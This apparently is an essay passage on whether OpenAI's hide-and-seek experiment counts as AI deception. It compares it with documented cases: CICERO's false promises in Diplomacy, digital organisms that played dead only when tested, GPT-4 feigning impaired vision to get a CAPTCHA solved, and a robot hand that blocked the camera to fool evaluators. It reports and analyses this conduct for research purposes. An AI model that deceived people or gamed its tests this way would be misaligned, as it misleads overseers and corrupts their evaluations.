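An arXiv search in late 2026 for surveys of AI deception that cite the hide-and-seek experiment returned two surveys and one experimental study, but the passages it found give other examples. The search may have missed citations in footnotes or bibliographies, but the results suggest that hide-and-seek is not a standard example.

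Park and colleagues argue that deception is especially likely when AI systems are trained to win games with a social element. One of their main cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and intended to be largely honest with the people it negotiated with. CICERO promised to support England while secretly arranging with Germany to attack. They also cite the feints of the StarCraft program AlphaStar and a much older case of digital organisms that learned to play dead.

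*Specification Gaming Examples* describes that last case in more detail. A researcher wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stay inactive there, then resume replicating outside it. When he randomised the test to prevent this, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

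CICERO's promise, AlphaStar's troop movements and the organisms' inactivity all signal something false to observers. The hiders' shelter does not, so by most definitions it is not deceptive. The experiment is, however, relevant to Chen, Fang and colleagues' claim that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when external conditions trigger it. The hiders had a strong incentive to control what their opponents saw, and they did so with solid walls. Perhaps they lacked the capability to do anything cleverer. But a system with an incentive to conceal does not always have an incentive to deceive, and it may have an easier way to get what it needs.

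The third result of the search, *Evolving Deception* (2026), is closer in subject to hide-and-seek. It studies language-model agents that compete in a bidding game and revise their strategies from round to round, and it analyses how competitive pressure makes deception emerge, intensify and stabilise. This process closely resembles an autocurriculum. However, the earlier cases of emergent deception it cites are poker bluffing and evolved programs that exploited loopholes in their evaluation. Hide-and-seek could serve as a precedent for its claim that competition produces strategies nobody asked for, but not for its claim that those strategies are deceptive.

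*The AI Risk Spectrum* is more telling than any of these because it includes the experiment but puts it under power-seeking, not deception. Its examples of deception are CICERO, AlphaStar and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have impaired vision. This choice may simply follow Park and colleagues, whom the paper cites for CICERO.

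Krakovna's list contains a case that writers could cite as an example of deception by blocking a view. In a 2017 experiment, human evaluators judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Like a hider with a box, the hand blocked a view, but the evaluators then falsely believed it had succeeded, and their belief determined the reward. OpenAI's hiders had no evaluator to fool, because the simulator calculated who was in view directly from the positions of the agents, boxes and walls.
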